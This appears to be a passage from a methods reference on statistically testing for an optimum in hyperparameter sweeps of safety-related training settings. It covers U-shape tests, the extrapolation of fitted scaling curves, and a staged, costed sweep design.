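A statistically significant squared term in a fitted parabola shows only that the curve bends, but researchers often conclude from it that the curve reverses direction. If a benefit grows with the logarithm of a setting, every increase helps, yet a parabola fitted to noise-free results at 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 peaks at 17.4, inside the tested range. Plotting against the logarithm of the setting would avoid the mistake here, but not for every curve that levels off, as the parabola through the unsafe-image results showed.

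Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, proposed a stricter test. For a curve y = a + bx + cx², a minimum inside the tested range requires a negative slope at the lowest tested value and a positive slope at the highest:

b + 2c·x_low < 0 and b + 2c·x_high > 0.

Each condition has its own one-sided test, and both must pass at the 5% level. Both pass exactly when the 90% Fieller interval for the turning point lies entirely inside the tested range.

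In the toxic-data sweep, Li and colleagues' DPO results pass on RealToxicityPrompts, with a p-value of 0.009 for the harder of the two conditions. On Toxigen they fail. At a 20% toxic share, the fitted curve rises by 3.3 points per step of 5 percentage points, but the standard error is 1.5, and with only two degrees of freedom the p-value is 0.08. (These are this reference's calculations, with the noise estimated from the scatter around the parabola.)

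Lind and Mehlum's test still assumes that the true curve is a parabola. Simonsohn's simulations in *Two-lines* (2017) showed that the test can find a U shape almost every time when there is none. His later post, *Bending Over Backwards* (2025), explains that steep data at one end can bend the fitted curve at the other. His example was a survey that reported that moderate AI use makes workers most creative. Many more answers came from the low end of the scale than from the high end, and when he removed the lowest ones, the downturn disappeared.

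Simonsohn's alternative fits two straight lines, one to the low values and one to the high values. There is a U shape if the slopes have opposite signs and each is significant. The lines needn't meet, because each only estimates the average slope on its own side. The breakpoint affects the test's power, so his procedure places it to give the weaker line more data. After a reader found a case with about 20% false positives, he added standard errors that allow the noise to differ between the two sides. The creativity survey failed this test, with a p-value of 0.81.

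A typical sweep has too few points to fit two lines, because with five values and one run each, one side gets at most two or three. A team can get the same protection by choosing three values in advance and running each several times. If the low and high values are both significantly worse than the middle one, the curve peaks somewhere between them, whatever its shape.

### Predicting outside the tested data

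None of these tests shows that a fitted curve can predict new results. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether fitted curves could do this, using thousands of models, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They estimated the accuracy that 98% of models stay below at a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted four kinds of curve to models from one period, then checked them on models from the next. The error below is the gap, in percentage points, between the intended 98% and the share of models that fell under the curve.

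| Curve | Error on the models used in the fit | Error on later models |
|---|---|---|
| One constant for all models | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| A separate constant for each range of compute | **1.7** | 2.8 |
| Flexible rising curve | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| S-shaped curve | 1.8 | **2.2** |

The curve that fitted best was only third best at predicting. The S-shaped curve's advantage was small, and on another measure of error it tied with the flexible curve. The check also covered only amounts of compute that the earlier models had reached, so it tested prediction over time, not extrapolation to larger models.

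Even so, on one of the six benchmarks, a set of hard mathematics problems, later models kept beating the limit predicted by the old curve. In a separate fit, the estimated limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the earliest date to 94% at the latest. More data from the earlier period would not have revealed that change. A team that wants to extrapolate a safety setting should therefore keep its largest model out of the fit, write down the predicted best value, and then sweep around that value.

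Zhang and colleagues also looked for cheaper ways to fit the curve. They chose models whose results would reduce its uncertainty most, while covering every range of compute, and recovered nearly the same curve for about 20% of the evaluation cost. The same principle applies to a sweep. Suppose a team tests three values, a distance h apart, with r runs at each, and the peak is near the middle. The fitted peak then has a standard error of about

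σ / (2|c| · h · √(2r)).

Runs on the slopes on either side determine the location of the fitted optimum, and extra runs at the middle value add almost nothing. Doubling h, the distance from the middle value to the outer ones, halves the standard error but roughly quadruples the error from a lopsided curve, as in the model-size sweeps. The outer values should be just far enough out to give clearly worse results.

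### A design for a sweep

1. Before the first run, define "best" as a weighted score or as a limit on one measure, and state the smallest difference that would matter. Set aside prompts that will play no part in the choice.
2. Try widely spaced values, including zero and the simplest alternative, such as a written safety instruction. Extend the range until the best value is bracketed. If there are two settings that could interact, vary them together.
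3. Repeat the runs at several values on both sides of the apparent peak, with new seeds. This gives an estimate of the noise and makes an interval for the peak possible.
4. Refit with other kinds of curve, and without each end point in turn. Adding a cubic term to the DPO fits in the toxic-data sweep moves the minima only from 14.4% to 14.8% and from 13.7% to 13.6%, so those locations don't depend much on the choice of a parabola. If the peak moves a long way or disappears, the sweep hasn't located it.
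5. Rerun the chosen value and a neighbor on each side, with new seeds and the prompts set aside at the start. This removes the winner's luck from the reported score and tests for a peak without assuming a curve.
6. Sweep a second model, and then a second task. On each, rerun the carried-over value beside the new best value to measure the regret. With sweeps at more sizes, the team could also estimate Kalra and Barkeshli's robustness exponent.
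7. Recommend a range, and say how much worse its ends are than its middle. A large error in location may cost little, as it did for Llama 3's token count. If one side is much steeper, recommend a value toward the gentler side.

### What it costs, and when less is enough

Suppose a difference of 2 points matters, and repeated runs of one setting have a standard deviation of 1 point, including noise from the prompts.

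| Stage | New runs | Total | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven widely spaced values, one run each | 7 | 7 | a region worth searching |
| Two more runs at five of them | 10 | 17 | a fitted optimum with an interval |
| Five new runs of the chosen value and two neighbors | 15 | 32 | a choice for this model and task |
| Second model: five values, then five new runs each of the old and new best | 15 | 47 | the regret on that model |
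| Second task: the same again | 15 | 62 | the regret on that task |

With five runs at each of three values, the team has at least about an 80% chance of confirming the peak if both neighbors are 2 points worse. If the neighbors don't turn out clearly worse, the team has learned that the top is fairly flat and can recommend the whole range.

Training Arif and colleagues' patch takes about 1.7 processor-hours, so all 62 runs would take about 105. Three runs would take about 5, and training the safer model that the patch imitates took about 96. One learning-rate run for Olmo 3 took over 9,000 processor-hours, so 62 such runs would take more than half a million. A developer at that scale has to do most of the runs on small models, then either accept an untested extrapolation or test the prediction with two or three large runs.

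Many decisions don't need the full design. One run per value is enough to rule out bad values when the effects are large. In Kaczér and colleagues' sweep on legal data, for example, a weight of 0.3 removed nearly all the misalignment, and no plausible amount of noise would reverse that. A small sweep is also enough when the results barely change across the range and the team only needs a reasonable value, as long as the team doesn't call that value the best. A steering strength is easy to sweep again for each new model, so a developer needn't prove that an old value transfers. Each new sweep still needs enough prompts to measure the harm rate, and the reported rate should come from a fresh set of prompts.
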